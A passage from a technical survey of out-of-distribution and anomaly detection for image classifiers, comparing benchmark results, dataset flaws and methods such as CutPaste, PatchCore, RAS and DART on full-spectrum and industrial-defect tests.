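| ARPL+CS | 79.9 / 74.6 | 83.5 / 75.5 | 94.8 / 83.6 | 87.0 / 77.7 |
| Outlier Exposure, Places | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 88.4 / 79.2 |
| Outlier Exposure, YFCC15M | 79.4 / 72.6 | 75.2 / 70.3 | 84.0 / 71.3 | 74.2 / 66.6 |

Outlier Exposure, the best method on the small images, fell behind cross-entropy. Over the eight columns of results, cross-entropy averaged 84.1%, while Outlier Exposure averaged 81.0% with Places and 74.2% with YFCC15M. (Wang and colleagues list the YFCC15M average as 71.1%, which doesn't match their eight figures.) Going from easy to hard classes lowered cross-entropy's score by 5 to 12 points, more than replacing cross-entropy with ARPL+CS did on any of the datasets.

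MSP and the largest logit performed almost equally here, averaging 80.68% and 80.74% on the ImageNet and bird classes. Wang and colleagues recommend scores that reflect the length of the feature vector, such as the largest logit, but at this scale the advantage of such scores came from images of familiar classes with a changed appearance.

### Flaws in the test images

**Resizing artefacts** can make an OOD dataset too easy. Shrinking LSUN photographs to the size of CIFAR-10 images can leave traces that CIFAR-10 images lack, and a detector may respond to those traces instead of the scene. Tack and colleagues made a corrected version of the set. CSI, trained on unlabeled CIFAR-10, scored 97.5% on the original resized set and 90.3% on the corrected one. Wang and colleagues also include resized LSUN images in their OOD data, as do Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier.

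**Known classes in the OOD data** have the opposite effect, because a detector is penalized for accepting images that it should accept. Suppose a tenth of an OOD dataset shows known classes and a perfect detector treats those images like other familiar images. It correctly orders all the pairs with novel images and half of the others, so its AUROC is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. STL-10, a common set of photographs, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so the same detector trained on CIFAR-10 would score only 55% on it.

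Pretraining can cause a similar problem by making supposedly novel classes familiar. ImageNet-OOD contains images from ImageNet-21K whose classes don't overlap with the 1,000 in standard ImageNet. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 54 models and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which had already been trained on these classes, had much higher AUROCs on this set than others of about the same accuracy.

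Much of Outlier Exposure's success comes from training on outliers that resemble the test data, according to Wang and colleagues. They found that detection got worse as the distance between the features of the training outliers and those of each OOD dataset grew. The 300,000 random images usually used as outliers for CIFAR-10 turned out to be close to the OOD test sets, and replacing them with YFCC15M brought no improvement. For ImageNet, it is hard to find a collection of outliers that covers the inputs a network might receive.

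A milder form of this problem affects the choice of settings. Genç and colleagues chose between MSP and entropy using a validation set from TinyImageNet, which also supplied one of the two near-OOD test sets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The effect is probably small, because the validation and test images were different and the two scores are similar. It could be large for a method with many settings, as Kamoi and Kobayashi found with Mahalanobis distance.

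The labels "near" and "far" also vary between studies. OpenOOD counts house numbers as far from CIFAR-10. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured distances in CLIP features, and their clustering put house numbers in a middle group, closer to CIFAR-10 than photographs of places are. Genç and colleagues found that networks trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 did no better on far data than on near data.

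### The argument that detectors measure something else

Li and colleagues attribute these inconsistencies to a more basic fault. A classifier learns to separate the known classes, but its training doesn't require it to learn what separates them from everything else. Some detectors test whether the classifier's features are unusual, and others measure how uncertain its choice among the known classes is, but neither is the same as testing whether the image comes from a different distribution.

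They give two reasons why unusual features are unreliable evidence of novelty. The first is that the network may never have learned the features that would reveal a novel image. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely because separating cats from vehicles doesn't require knowing how cats differ from dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

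Even when the useful features exist, they can't be identified from familiar images alone. For four ImageNet classifiers, Li and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance on the leading principal components of the ID and OOD features together, and chose the number of components that gave the best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But it requires the OOD images, and the best components for one dataset didn't suit others. Selecting 32 components to suit ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of the plants and animals in iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues designed to reduce the influence of uninformative features, gave little or no improvement on the transformers.

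Confidence scores have different problems. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to choose even though the photograph is familiar. MSP and similar scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Confidence can also be high on unfamiliar classes. A network trained only on cars and trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks. MSP's FPR95 averaged 66.5% over 14 networks and three OOD datasets.

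Li and colleagues argue that the usual remedies do not fix the fault. Adding a feature score to a confidence score helped on textures but not consistently elsewhere. Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure how much plausible models disagree, and that disagreement disappears as in-distribution data accumulate, even though novel images still exist. Training an extra "unknown" class worked only for novelties similar to the unknown examples used in training. When the network was trained with keyboards and porcupines as known classes and cups and skyscrapers as unknown ones, it recognised bottles and cans as unknown but failed on hamsters and mice.

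A density model doesn't solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is novel are

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] × [P(OOD) / P(ID)]

A density model estimates only p(x | ID). Li and colleagues illustrate this limitation with two Gaussians of variance 1, one centred at 0 for familiar data and one centred at 2 for novel data. A density model centred at 0 fits the familiar data perfectly and detects the novel data with an AUROC of 85.5%. A model centred infinitely far to the left fits the familiar data very poorly, but reaches 92.1% because it ranks larger values as more novel.

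They found the same conflict in the features of an ImageNet classifier. As they gradually replaced the Mahalanobis covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the score into Euclidean distance, the fit to the familiar data got worse and detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

### How far the argument goes

Some of the claims are stronger than the experiments support. Li and colleagues estimated the error that no feature-based method can avoid by training a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features and treating its remaining error as irreducible. But a nonlinear detector could do better. If ID features filled a ball and OOD features lay in a shell around it, no linear classifier would separate them well, while distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. The estimate therefore shows that detection is hard, but it doesn't set a lower bound on the error.

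In the Gaussian example, the badly fitting model has the higher AUROC only because the novel data happen to lie to the right. If they lay to the left, its AUROC would be 7.9%, while the model centred at 0 would still score 85.5%. The formula for the odds contains p(x | OOD), so any method, including the "principled approaches" that Li and colleagues call for, needs some assumption about novel data. A developer who can't make a good assumption may reasonably prefer a score that is never the best but rarely fails badly.

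A detector that flags ambiguous images of known classes as novel is a bigger problem for some purposes than others. Someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong labels has reason to flag ambiguous images as well as novel ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that plain probability scores worked best for detecting errors on known classes. The problem is most serious for a user who wants to collect new classes, because ambiguous familiar images would fill the collection.

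Contrastive training can give the network a reason to learn the missing features, because it can preserve details that a classifier would drop, as in the two-dimensional example by Winkens and colleagues. When trained only on cats, CSI detected dogs with an AUROC of 67.0%. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks scored 53.7%, but the two tests differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, and 67% is still poor.

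Li and colleagues list CSI among the feature-based methods but did not test it. The closest method they tested is DINO, which learns without labels by matching different views of an image but, unlike contrastive training, uses no negatives. The table gives FPR95 for MSP with ordinary training and with DINO.

| Network | OOD data | Ordinary training | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-OOD | 77.4% | 80.4% |
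| ResNet-50 | Textures | 66.2% | 68.1% |
| ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | 70.3% | 64.4% |
| Small ViT | ImageNet-OOD | 79.7% | 76.1% |
| Small ViT | Textures | 67.2% | 61.2% |

The differences are small and go in both directions. But MSP measures a classifier's confidence, so it may ignore any extra detail in the features. A better test would be to train one network with cross-entropy and another with CSI on the same images, then apply the same distance score to both.

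Even with richer features, a detector would still need a way to choose which ones to use. If a network encodes lighting, pose and background as well as species, a familiar image can look unusual in more ways. CSI addresses this by training the network to treat rotated copies of an image as different from the original. This is similar to training with an "unknown" class and has the same weakness, as CSI's poor results with rotation on textures showed.

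## Results when familiar classes change in appearance

Some researchers treat a corrupted or restyled image of a familiar class as out-of-distribution and give a detector credit for flagging it. Others use the full-spectrum test, which counts such images as in-distribution, so the detector must accept them along with ordinary images of familiar classes and still reject new classes.

### Opposite results from the same score

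Suppose a classifier knows dogs but not wolves, and three detectors give these scores, with higher meaning more familiar:

| Detector | Clear dog | Blurred dog | Clear wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Detector A passes a corruption test because it scores the clear dog higher than the blurred one. It also passes an ordinary new-class test, where the clear dog is the only familiar image. In the full-spectrum test, where the blurred dog also counts as familiar, it gets only one of two pairs right because it scores the wolf higher than the blurred dog. Detector B gives both dogs the same score, so it performs at chance on the corruption test, but it scores both higher than the wolf and is perfect on the full-spectrum test.

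Detector C has an AUROC of 100% on both tests, but its user still has to choose between them because a threshold of 0.8 rejects the blurred dog, while 0.6 accepts it.

The full-spectrum AUROC is a weighted average. If a share w of the familiar images has changed in appearance, then

A_full = (1 − w) A_clean + w A_changed

where A_clean and A_changed compare the unchanged and changed familiar images with the new classes. If w is one half and the AUROC drops from 90% to 60% when the changed images are added, A_changed is only 30%. A new class then usually looks more familiar than a restyled image of a known one.

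### What each training task should do

Cross-entropy trains a network to separate the known classes. If style carries no information about class, the network can discard it and may then miss a change of style. But a change such as blur may also raise a dog image's novelty score, because it can erase the details of fur and ears that the network uses to recognise dogs. The training task alone therefore doesn't determine how high a blurred dog's novelty score will be.

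Contrastive training that aligns augmented versions of the same image should make a network ignore the changes those augmentations apply. Chen and colleagues' experiment with noise supports this for the projection head's output but not for the encoder's features, so a detector that uses the encoder's features could still flag noisy images as novel.

Shifting transformations should make a detector more likely to flag familiar classes that have changed in the same way. CSI treats rotated copies of an image as different instances and recoloured copies as the same instance, so it should flag a tilted dog and accept a recoloured one. If a developer used blur as the shifting transformation, CSI should learn to flag blurred dogs, which is an error in the full-spectrum test. UNODE should make the same error whenever a restyled image resembles one of its artificial negatives.

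Tack and colleagues evaluated CSI by how well it detected new classes, which doesn't test these predictions. Their OOD-ness measurements are a closer test. In those, plain SimCLR separated clear images from blurred ones well above chance, even though it hadn't been trained to treat blurred copies as different instances.

None of the comparisons below includes CSI or UNODE, and none uses restyled images of familiar classes to test a classifier against a contrastive network trained without class labels. The closest comparison uses contrastive training with class labels.

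### Classifiers trained on a single visual domain

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers whose training images all come from one visual domain, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. The images share a general look, which therefore can't help separate the classes. They argue that training then causes "domain-sensitivity collapse", in which the features vary almost entirely along directions that separate the classes and hardly at all along directions that would reveal an image from another domain.

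A linear model shows why. Let each input be

x = y·a + s

where y is +1 or −1 depending on the class, a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is variation unrelated to class. Training also penalises large weights. Any weight on s adds to the penalty without improving classification, so the best solution gives s no weight. A change perpendicular to a then leaves the features unchanged, and no score computed from those features can detect it.

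To measure collapse in deep networks, Yang and colleagues used the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the features really use:

r = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the total variance along principal component i. If two components each hold half the variance, the effective rank is 2, even if the network has 2,048 features. For six of eight single-domain datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. The two exceptions were the datasets of rock and waste photographs, where images within a class vary much more.

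The researchers withheld about a third of each dataset's classes as new classes from the same domain. The images from other domains were digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, small photographs of objects and chest X-rays. The table gives average AUROCs over the eight datasets for a 50-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. DINOv2 was trained without labels on a large, varied image collection and was not trained further here.

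| Training | Score | Other domains | Withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | MSP | 81.0% | 73.0% |
| Cross-entropy | Mahalanobis | 91.2% | 72.4% |
| Cross-entropy | k-th neighbour | 87.4% | 72.2% |
| Supervised contrastive | Mahalanobis | 85.9% | 60.2% |
| Supervised contrastive | k-th neighbour | 82.7% | 72.7% |
| DINOv2, unchanged | Mahalanobis | 99.6% | 62.3% |

Contrastive training with labels did worse than cross-entropy in three of the four comparisons and better by only half a point in the fourth. This fits how the method works, since pulling each class together does no more than cross-entropy to make the network represent what all the classes share. The result doesn't carry over to CSI, which trains without labels and must tell individual images apart.

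The collapse is also less complete than the theory might suggest. The theorem assumes that unfamiliar images, like familiar ones, produce almost no activity outside the class directions. But when Yang and colleagues measured that activity on the six collapsed datasets, it was higher for OOD images than for familiar ones in 28 of 30 runs. Mahalanobis distance can amplify this weak remaining signal.

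Suppose familiar features have a variance of 0.0001 along some unused direction, and a foreign image lies 0.05 from their mean along it. This adds only 0.0025 to the squared Euclidean distance but 0.0025/0.0001 = 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. Developers often add a small constant to every variance to stabilise the calculation. A constant of 0.01 reduces the Mahalanobis contribution to about 0.25, which is again too small to distinguish the foreign image.

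The researchers' remedy, teacher-guided training, uses DINOv2 as a teacher. It takes DINOv2's features for each training image, removes the part that separates the classes, and trains the classifier to predict what is left, u(x), from its own features z:

L = L_class + λ(1 − cos(h(z), u(x)))

Here L_class is the cross-entropy loss, h is a small extra network, and λ was 1. After training, the developer discards h and the teacher. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC rose from 91.2% to 95.6% on other domains and from 72.4% to 77.6% on withheld classes. The effective rank for yoga photographs rose from 4.5 to 47.0, but accuracy on that dataset fell by 4.1 points.

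Tests that use images from other domains change both class and appearance, so they don't measure whether a detector still accepts a familiar class when only its appearance changes. A network that learns to represent appearance might well raise more false alarms when, for example, a hospital changes the stain on its slides.

### Flagging only the changes that affect the classifier

Some changes in appearance make a classifier fail and others don't matter to it. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, designed a score to respond mainly to the harmful ones. It combines the classifier's sensitivity to each pixel with a model of which images are probable:

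T(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

In their CIFAR-10 tests, f(x) is the probability of the predicted class. The gradient ∇f gives the effect of each pixel on that probability, and Δf is the sum of its second derivatives. The vector ∇log p points towards more probable images, and a diffusion model estimates it. Under mild conditions, T averages zero over the training distribution p. For a test distribution q, the average is

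−E_q[∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x)/p(x))]

so a shift contributes only to the extent that it lines up with the classifier's sensitivity.

In a two-dimensional test, the training data followed a standard Gaussian and the network had to predict x₂ − x₁. For a perfect predictor, Δf is zero, ∇f is (−1, 1) and ∇log p is −x, so T(x) = x₁ − x₂. Moving the centre of the data 10 units to (7.07, 7.07) leaves the average of T at zero, and the predictions remain correct. Moving it to (7.07, −7.07) instead raises the average to 14.1. The two shifts are equally improbable according to a density score. Kozyra and Reinert found that with a trained network, TASTE also tracked the prediction error as they rotated the direction of the shift.

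Handwritten digits gave a similar result. Moving a digit within a larger frame changed neither the classifier's accuracy nor the TASTE score. Rotating the digit lowered accuracy and raised the score.

The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. The table gives AUROCs for an 18-layer ResNet, with every altered image counted as OOD. The last column gives the average AUROC over datasets such as house numbers and textures.

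| Score | Corruptions | Milder perturbations | Adversarial attacks | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.2% | 59.8% | 35.8% | 80.3% |
| Energy | 62.6% | 61.1% | 35.5% | 85.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.8% | 56.2% | 58.2% | 81.9% |
| TASTE | 61.9% | 59.5% | 61.4% | 76.5% |

None of the ten methods compared scored above 62.6% on corruptions. That is poor if the goal is to flag every corrupted image, but TASTE is designed to ignore corruptions that leave the classifier's output unchanged, and the test counts these as misses. A fairer test would separate the corrupted images that the classifier gets wrong from those it gets right.

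TASTE's best result was on adversarial images, which attackers design to change the classifier's output, but it led the next-best method, ReAct, by less than two points. On other datasets it did much worse than the energy score. Sensitivity to the classifier's output apparently helps more with finding damaging changes to familiar classes than with finding new classes.

Kozyra and Reinert dropped Δf for ImageNet because estimating it for a thousand classes was impractical. TASTE had an AUROC of 68.2% on other datasets when it used only the predicted class. A version that adds up the strongest positive and negative responses across all classes reached 84.9%. ViM, a score that combines logits with the part of the features outside their main directions, reached 94.3%.

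### Corruption and style at different depths

A detector that uses only features from the end of the network may miss a corruption that was visible in earlier layers. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* with SAID, a method that adds a sparse autoencoder at each of several layers of a trained classifier. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activity from a small number of active units. For their vision transformer, each autoencoder had 2,048 units and kept the 128 or 384 most active, depending on the layer. Many units respond to something a person can name, such as spiders on a web or vivid yellow and orange colours.

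For each layer l, SAID stores the average code μ of every class. It compares a new image's code zₗ with the average for the predicted class c and takes the mean over the layers:

S(x) = (1/L) Σₗ sim(zₗ, μ_c,ₗ)

In this formula, L is the number of layers and sim is cosine similarity. Karmacharya and colleagues counted changed images of familiar classes as OOD and reported that SAID had the highest average AUROC of eight detectors, both for these images and for new classes. On new classes, it led by three points with the transformer (92.4% against 89.4%) and by 0.3 points with a ResNet.

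Codes from the transformer's fourth and seventh layers separated corrupted images from clear ones and grouped the corrupted images by type of corruption. In the final layer, corrupted and clear images largely overlapped, but new classes from NINCO were easiest to detect there.

This suggests that choosing different layers could adapt SAID to either test. Suppose a blurred dog has similarities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 at four successive layers, and a wolf has 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Averaged over all four layers, the wolf scores 0.725 and the blurred dog 0.65, so the wolf looks more familiar. Averaged over only the last two layers, the dog scores 0.85 and the wolf 0.55, which is the order the full-spectrum test requires.

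Using only late layers probably won't make a detector ignore every kind of change in appearance. ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes as drawings and other renditions, was easiest to separate from ordinary photographs in the final layer, so a detector using only late layers would still have the evidence that makes a drawing of a dog look unfamiliar.

### Full-spectrum scores

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* reported in 2022 that detectors did badly when restyled images counted as familiar, and newer methods still do. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) ran more than 20 detectors, including their own method, RAS, on the full-spectrum test.

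RAS sorts the last-layer activations of each familiar image and averages them rank by rank to create a profile. For a new image, it keeps the order of the activations but replaces their values with those in the profile. If the profile is (5, 2, 1), activations of (8, 0, 3) and (0.8, 0, 0.3) both become (5, 1, 2). The score therefore depends on the order of the activations, so a change that weakens them all by the same factor has no effect.

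The table compares results on the ordinary and full-spectrum tests for the energy score alone and with each of two adjustments. One of these, ReAct, caps unusually large activations. Each figure is the AUROC averaged over the same five OOD datasets.

| Score | ImageNet-200, ordinary | ImageNet-200, full-spectrum | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 87.5% | 59.0% | 84.0% | 66.7% |
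| Energy with ReAct | 88.1% | 60.9% | 87.2% | 73.6% |
| Energy with RAS | 89.5% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 70.3% |

Adding the changed images lowered these detectors' scores by 13 to 29 points. Since each full-spectrum figure is a weighted average, the detectors must have scored even lower on the changed images alone than the table shows. RAS beat plain energy by a wider margin in the full-spectrum test than in the ordinary one, which fits its insensitivity to overall weakening, but the gain recovered only a small part of the loss. ASH, which removes most of the activations and can rescale the rest, had the best average, reaching 67.2% on ImageNet-200 and 76.3% on ImageNet.

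These averages include textures, which differ so much from objects that a detector can reject them even if it accepts a restyled dog. The hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark are closer to the problem of the blurred dog and the wolf. With ImageNet-200 as the familiar data, 15 of the 23 detectors scored below 50% on these classes, and the best reached 59.1%. With ImageNet as the familiar data, ViM's AUROC was 93.1% on textures but only 45.9% on the hard classes.

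Guglielmo and Masana also measured the classifier's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and found that RAS left it about the same on average. However, classification accuracy does not measure how well a detector distinguishes corrupted images of familiar classes from images of new classes.

### Comparing parts instead of whole images

A dog in a drawing still has ears, legs and a tail in the usual places. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a detector, CoOD, which is meant to tolerate natural variation while rejecting small differences in meaning. A language model lists the parts of each known class, and a vision-language model locates them in the image. CoOD then adds two scores, one for whether each part looks right and one for whether the parts fit together. In the researchers' example, the first score distinguishes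 a bucket from baskets by the texture of its body, and the second distinguishes a cup by the position of its handle.

Their argument for using many parts is statistical. Suppose each expected part is present with probability 0.9 in familiar images and 0.6 in novel ones, independently of the others, and the detector counts the parts it finds. If the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, a normal approximation gives a false positive rate of about 20% with nine parts and 7% with 16.

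Blur and style changes are a problem for the independence assumption because they affect every part of an image at once. If blur lowered the detection probability for a dog's parts from 0.9 to 0.6, the blurred dog would have the same expected count as a novel animal, however many parts the detector checked. Liu and colleagues show that correlation between parts typically raises the false positive rate, and they try to reduce it by blurring everything outside the part being examined. This removes interference from the background but can't undo a change to the whole image.

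CoOD reportedly cut the false positive rate by about 55% on CUB, a benchmark of bird species. This result supports the claim about small differences between classes, but it doesn't test whether the detector accepts a familiar bird in an unfamiliar style.

### Following a change that affects every image

Fog or a dirty lens changes images of familiar and novel objects alike. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, by Lee and colleagues, introduces DART, a detector that exploits this by updating its reference points as images arrive. Suppose dogs have a feature value of 0 and wolves 4, and a detector rejects anything more than 2 units from the stored dog average. If fog adds 3 to every value, the detector rejects the dogs as well. But dogs and wolves are still 4 units apart, so a detector that moved its reference points to 3 and 7 could separate them as before.

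DART keeps one prototype for familiar images and one for novel ones, and scores an image with features z by its relative distance to the two:

s(z) = 1 − ‖z − p_ID‖ / (‖z − p_ID‖ + ‖z − p_OOD‖)

In the first batch, DART uses MSP to guess which images are novel, then averages each group's features to get two prototypes. In later batches it divides the images using its own scores and moves each prototype partway towards the new group average. Wrong guesses could leave the prototypes swapped, so DART periodically compares them with a fresh MSP-based estimate and switches them back if necessary. It also averages scores over several layers, because noise reduced the separation mostly in late layers and defocus blur mostly in early ones.

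On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues report that DART's AUROC was at least 9.0 points higher than that of earlier methods when all images were severely corrupted, and 5.1 points higher on clear images. Half of each batch in the main tests was novel, so DART had many examples for estimating its second prototype. A camera that rarely records a new class would supply far fewer. The tests also applied the same corruption to familiar and novel images, so the task was to distinguish blurred dogs from blurred wolves, which is easier than distinguishing a blurred dog from a clear wolf.

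## Results on defects, textures and tabular data

A scratched capsule belongs to the same class as an intact one and has the same orientation in the photograph. A network trained to recognise rotations can identify the rotation of either just as easily, so its novelty score may not reflect the scratch. Good results on new classes are therefore weak evidence that a method can detect defects.

MVTec AD is the usual benchmark for defect detection. *Multi-AD* (2026) describes it as 5,354 images in 15 categories. Five categories are textures, such as carpet and wood, and ten are objects, such as capsules, screws and toothbrushes. The images show 73 types of defect, including scratches, stains and missing parts. Developers normally train one detector per category, using only intact examples.

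### Why a small fault is easy to miss

Many encoders finish by averaging features over all positions in the image, which can hide small defects. For an image 256 pixels wide and high, an 18-layer ResNet averages a grid of 8 × 8 = 64 positions. Suppose a feature normally varies independently at each position with a standard deviation of 1, and a scratch shifts it by 10 at one position. The average moves by only 10/64, or about 0.16. The standard deviation of the average is 1/8 = 0.125, so this is a shift of 1.25 standard deviations, which is within normal variation. A detector that examined each position separately would find a shift of 10 standard deviations at the scratch.

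The training task can make this worse. Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, point out that faults in a texture often look the same after the transformations the network learns to recognise. Contrastive training pushes normal images apart, which Sohn and colleagues had already described as a problem for one-class detection. Lunardi, Banabila and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection*, argue that this problem is worse when the normal images are nearly identical, as images of intact capsules are.

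Mirzaei and colleagues compared several detectors on defects, brain scans and new classes. The table gives AUROC in percent. PatchCore and ReContrast use pretrained networks, and the other detectors start from random weights.

| Method | MVTec AD | Brain scans | One-class CIFAR-10 | One-class SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 67.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Golan and El-Yaniv | 66.4 | 51.8 | 86.0 | 87.5 |
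| Rotation and shift prediction | 65.8 | 54.3 | 90.1 | 89.1 |
| CSI | 65.6 | 60.9 | 94.3 | 96.0 |
| UNODE | 95.3 | 89.6 | 95.4 | 96.3 |
| PatchCore | 99.6 | 75.5 | 67.2 | 52.1 |
| ReContrast | 99.5 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 65.6 |

CSI scores almost 30 points higher than Deep SVDD on CIFAR-10 but slightly lower on MVTec AD. The comparison does not include GOAD, which Bergman and Hoshen did not test on defects. On images, GOAD uses the same flips, shifts and rotations as Golan and El-Yaniv's method, so it would probably do about as badly on defects.

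In *CutPaste*, Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021) got a somewhat better average of 73.1% from rotation prediction, with feature density as the score. Results for single categories ranged from 99.1% on toothbrushes to 29.7% on carpet, with 71.8% on capsules and 35.8% on screws. The screws lie at varying angles in the photographs, so the network has no usual orientation to learn. A result far below 50% means that defective images tended to score as more familiar than intact ones. A developer without defective examples could not know that the score should be reversed.

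### CutPaste: learning to spot a misplaced patch

Li and colleagues designed a training task around local irregularities. They make an artificial defect in three steps:

1. Cut a small rectangle of random size and proportions from an intact image.
2. Optionally rotate the patch or change its pixel values slightly.
3. Paste it at a random place in the same image.

A classifier g then learns to distinguish intact images x from altered ones CP(x), using the loss

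L = E[ CE(g(x), 0) + CE(g(CP(x)), 1) ]

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss, and E is the average over the training images. A variant pastes a long, thin strip that resembles a scar. The full method uses both patches and strips, and trains the classifier to distinguish three classes: intact, patch and strip.

After training, the developer fits one Gaussian to the features of the intact images and scores a new image by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, without using the classifier's output. Kernel density estimation assumes less about the data's distribution but needs many examples, and MVTec AD has only 60 to 391 training images per category.

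Li and colleagues kept the network and score the same and changed the training task:

| What the network learns to recognise | Textures | Objects | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 62.3% | 78.6% | 73.1% |
| A grey rectangle | 64.9% | 74.5% | 71.3% |
| A rectangle of random colour | 70.5% | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| A patch with altered colours | 80.1% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| A pasted patch | 91.7% | 90.5% | 90.9% |
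| A pasted strip | 95.7% | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| Patch and strip as separate classes | 97.0% | 94.3% | 95.2% |

A network can detect a grey rectangle by its colour alone, but a pasted patch has the same colours and texture as the object, so the network has to detect where a pattern or an edge breaks off.

The artificial defects don't need to look like real ones. When Li and colleagues plotted the network's features, the artificial and real defects hardly overlapped, but both were separate from the intact images. The network also detected digits, ellipses and hearts pasted onto the images, with an average AUROC of 98.3%, although it had never trained on such shapes.

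The ranking reverses on one-class CIFAR-10, where rotation prediction scored 91.3% and CutPaste 69.4%. A pasted patch interrupts a surface much as a scratch does, but a photograph of a truck has no more interruptions of this kind than a photograph of a dog. These methods work only if solving the training task depends on something that the novelty changes. Rotation prediction depends on shape and pose, which change with a new class but not with a scratch.

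### Contrastive training with artificial defects

Lunardi and colleagues' method, FIRM, adds artificial defects to contrastive training. It uses the supervised contrastive loss but changes which views count as positives. For a normal image, the positives are the other views of all normal images in the batch, while for an artificial defect, the only positive is the other view of the same defect.

A batch with two intact bottles, one artificial scratch and one pasted patch gives eight views, two of each. A view of the first bottle has three positives, one from the same bottle and two from the other, and four negatives. A view of the scratch has one positive and six negatives, including both views of the pasted patch. Training therefore pulls the representations of the bottles together and pushes those of the defects away from the bottles and from each other.

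Treating each type of defect as a separate class makes sense because a scratch and a missing part have little in common. Lunardi and colleagues tested detection of new classes using rotated copies as artificial outliers, and got better results when they separated the three rotations than when they grouped them together. Li and colleagues had found a similar effect on MVTec AD, where merging patches and strips into one class lowered the AUROC from 95.2% to 94.3%.

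On industrial images, FIRM trains on patches instead of whole photographs. Lunardi and colleagues report that it outperformed several detectors trained with labels marking the defective pixels.

### When defects slip into the training data

All these methods assume that the training images contain no defective products. In *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat*, Yoon, Sohn and colleagues (2021) found that CutPaste lost more than six AUROC points on MVTec AD when 10% of the training images were defective, while their method, SRR, lost less than one.

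SRR divides the training images into groups and fits a separate one-class detector to each. It keeps an image only if every detector accepts it, retrains the encoder on the remaining images, and repeats the process. When 6% of the images were defective, one setting caught 80% of the defects, but only 31.7% of the images it removed were defective. In a set of 1,000 images, it would remove 48 of the 60 defective ones and about 103 good ones. Losing those good images evidently does less harm than keeping the defective ones would.

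### Comparing patches with a pretrained network

PatchCore runs intact images through a network pretrained on ImageNet and stores the features of small patches. It flags a new image if the features of any patch are far from all the stored ones. This avoids the averaging problem and needs no training task on the product images.

By 2023, such methods had almost reached the maximum score on MVTec AD. *ReContrast* (2023) reports an AUROC of 99.5% for its own detector and 99.1% for PatchCore. Mirzaei and colleagues later listed PatchCore at 99.6%, slightly ahead of ReContrast, so scores on MVTec AD no longer show which of the two is better. On VisA, another industrial dataset, ReContrast averaged 97.5%, but a single detector covering every VisA category scored only 77.7% on capsules.

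Much of the advantage comes from pretraining. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the features of a pretrained EfficientNet image network. This scored 94.5%, close to what CutPaste had achieved from random weights. Fine-tuning the network with CutPaste raised the score to 96.6%. With features from a different level of the network, fine-tuning raised the score only from 96.8% to 97.1%, and the score on screws fell from 92.0% to 86.6%.

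CutPaste can also locate defects within an image when it is trained on patches. Li and colleagues trained a version on patches of 64 × 64 pixels and moved it across each image in steps of four pixels, scoring 2,401 patches per image. It separated defective from intact pixels with an AUROC of 96.0%, compared with 88.3% for a heat map derived from the whole-image network.

PatchCore's weakness is the opposite of CSI's. In the comparison by Mirzaei and colleagues, it scored 67.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.1% on house numbers, the latter barely above chance. Different digits consist of much the same strokes, so a detector trained on 1s may find no unusual patch in a 7. Mirzaei and colleagues regard PatchCore's weakness as overfitting to MVTec AD, and recommend judging a method by the average and spread of its scores over many datasets. UNODE does well by that standard, though they designed both the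 standard and the method.

### Random maps for tabular data

Sound recordings have natural counterparts to an image's rotation, such as a change of pitch. A row of a table doesn't, because its columns have no fixed order and no neighbours. GOAD instead multiplies the row x by a random matrix:

T(x, m) = Wₘx + bₘ

Each map m has its own matrix Wₘ and constant bₘ. Bergman and Hoshen drew the matrix entries from a normal distribution, set the constants to zero, and used 64 maps on their largest dataset and 256 on the others. GOAD trains a network to recognise which map produced each result, and scores a new row with the same distance-based rule it uses for images.

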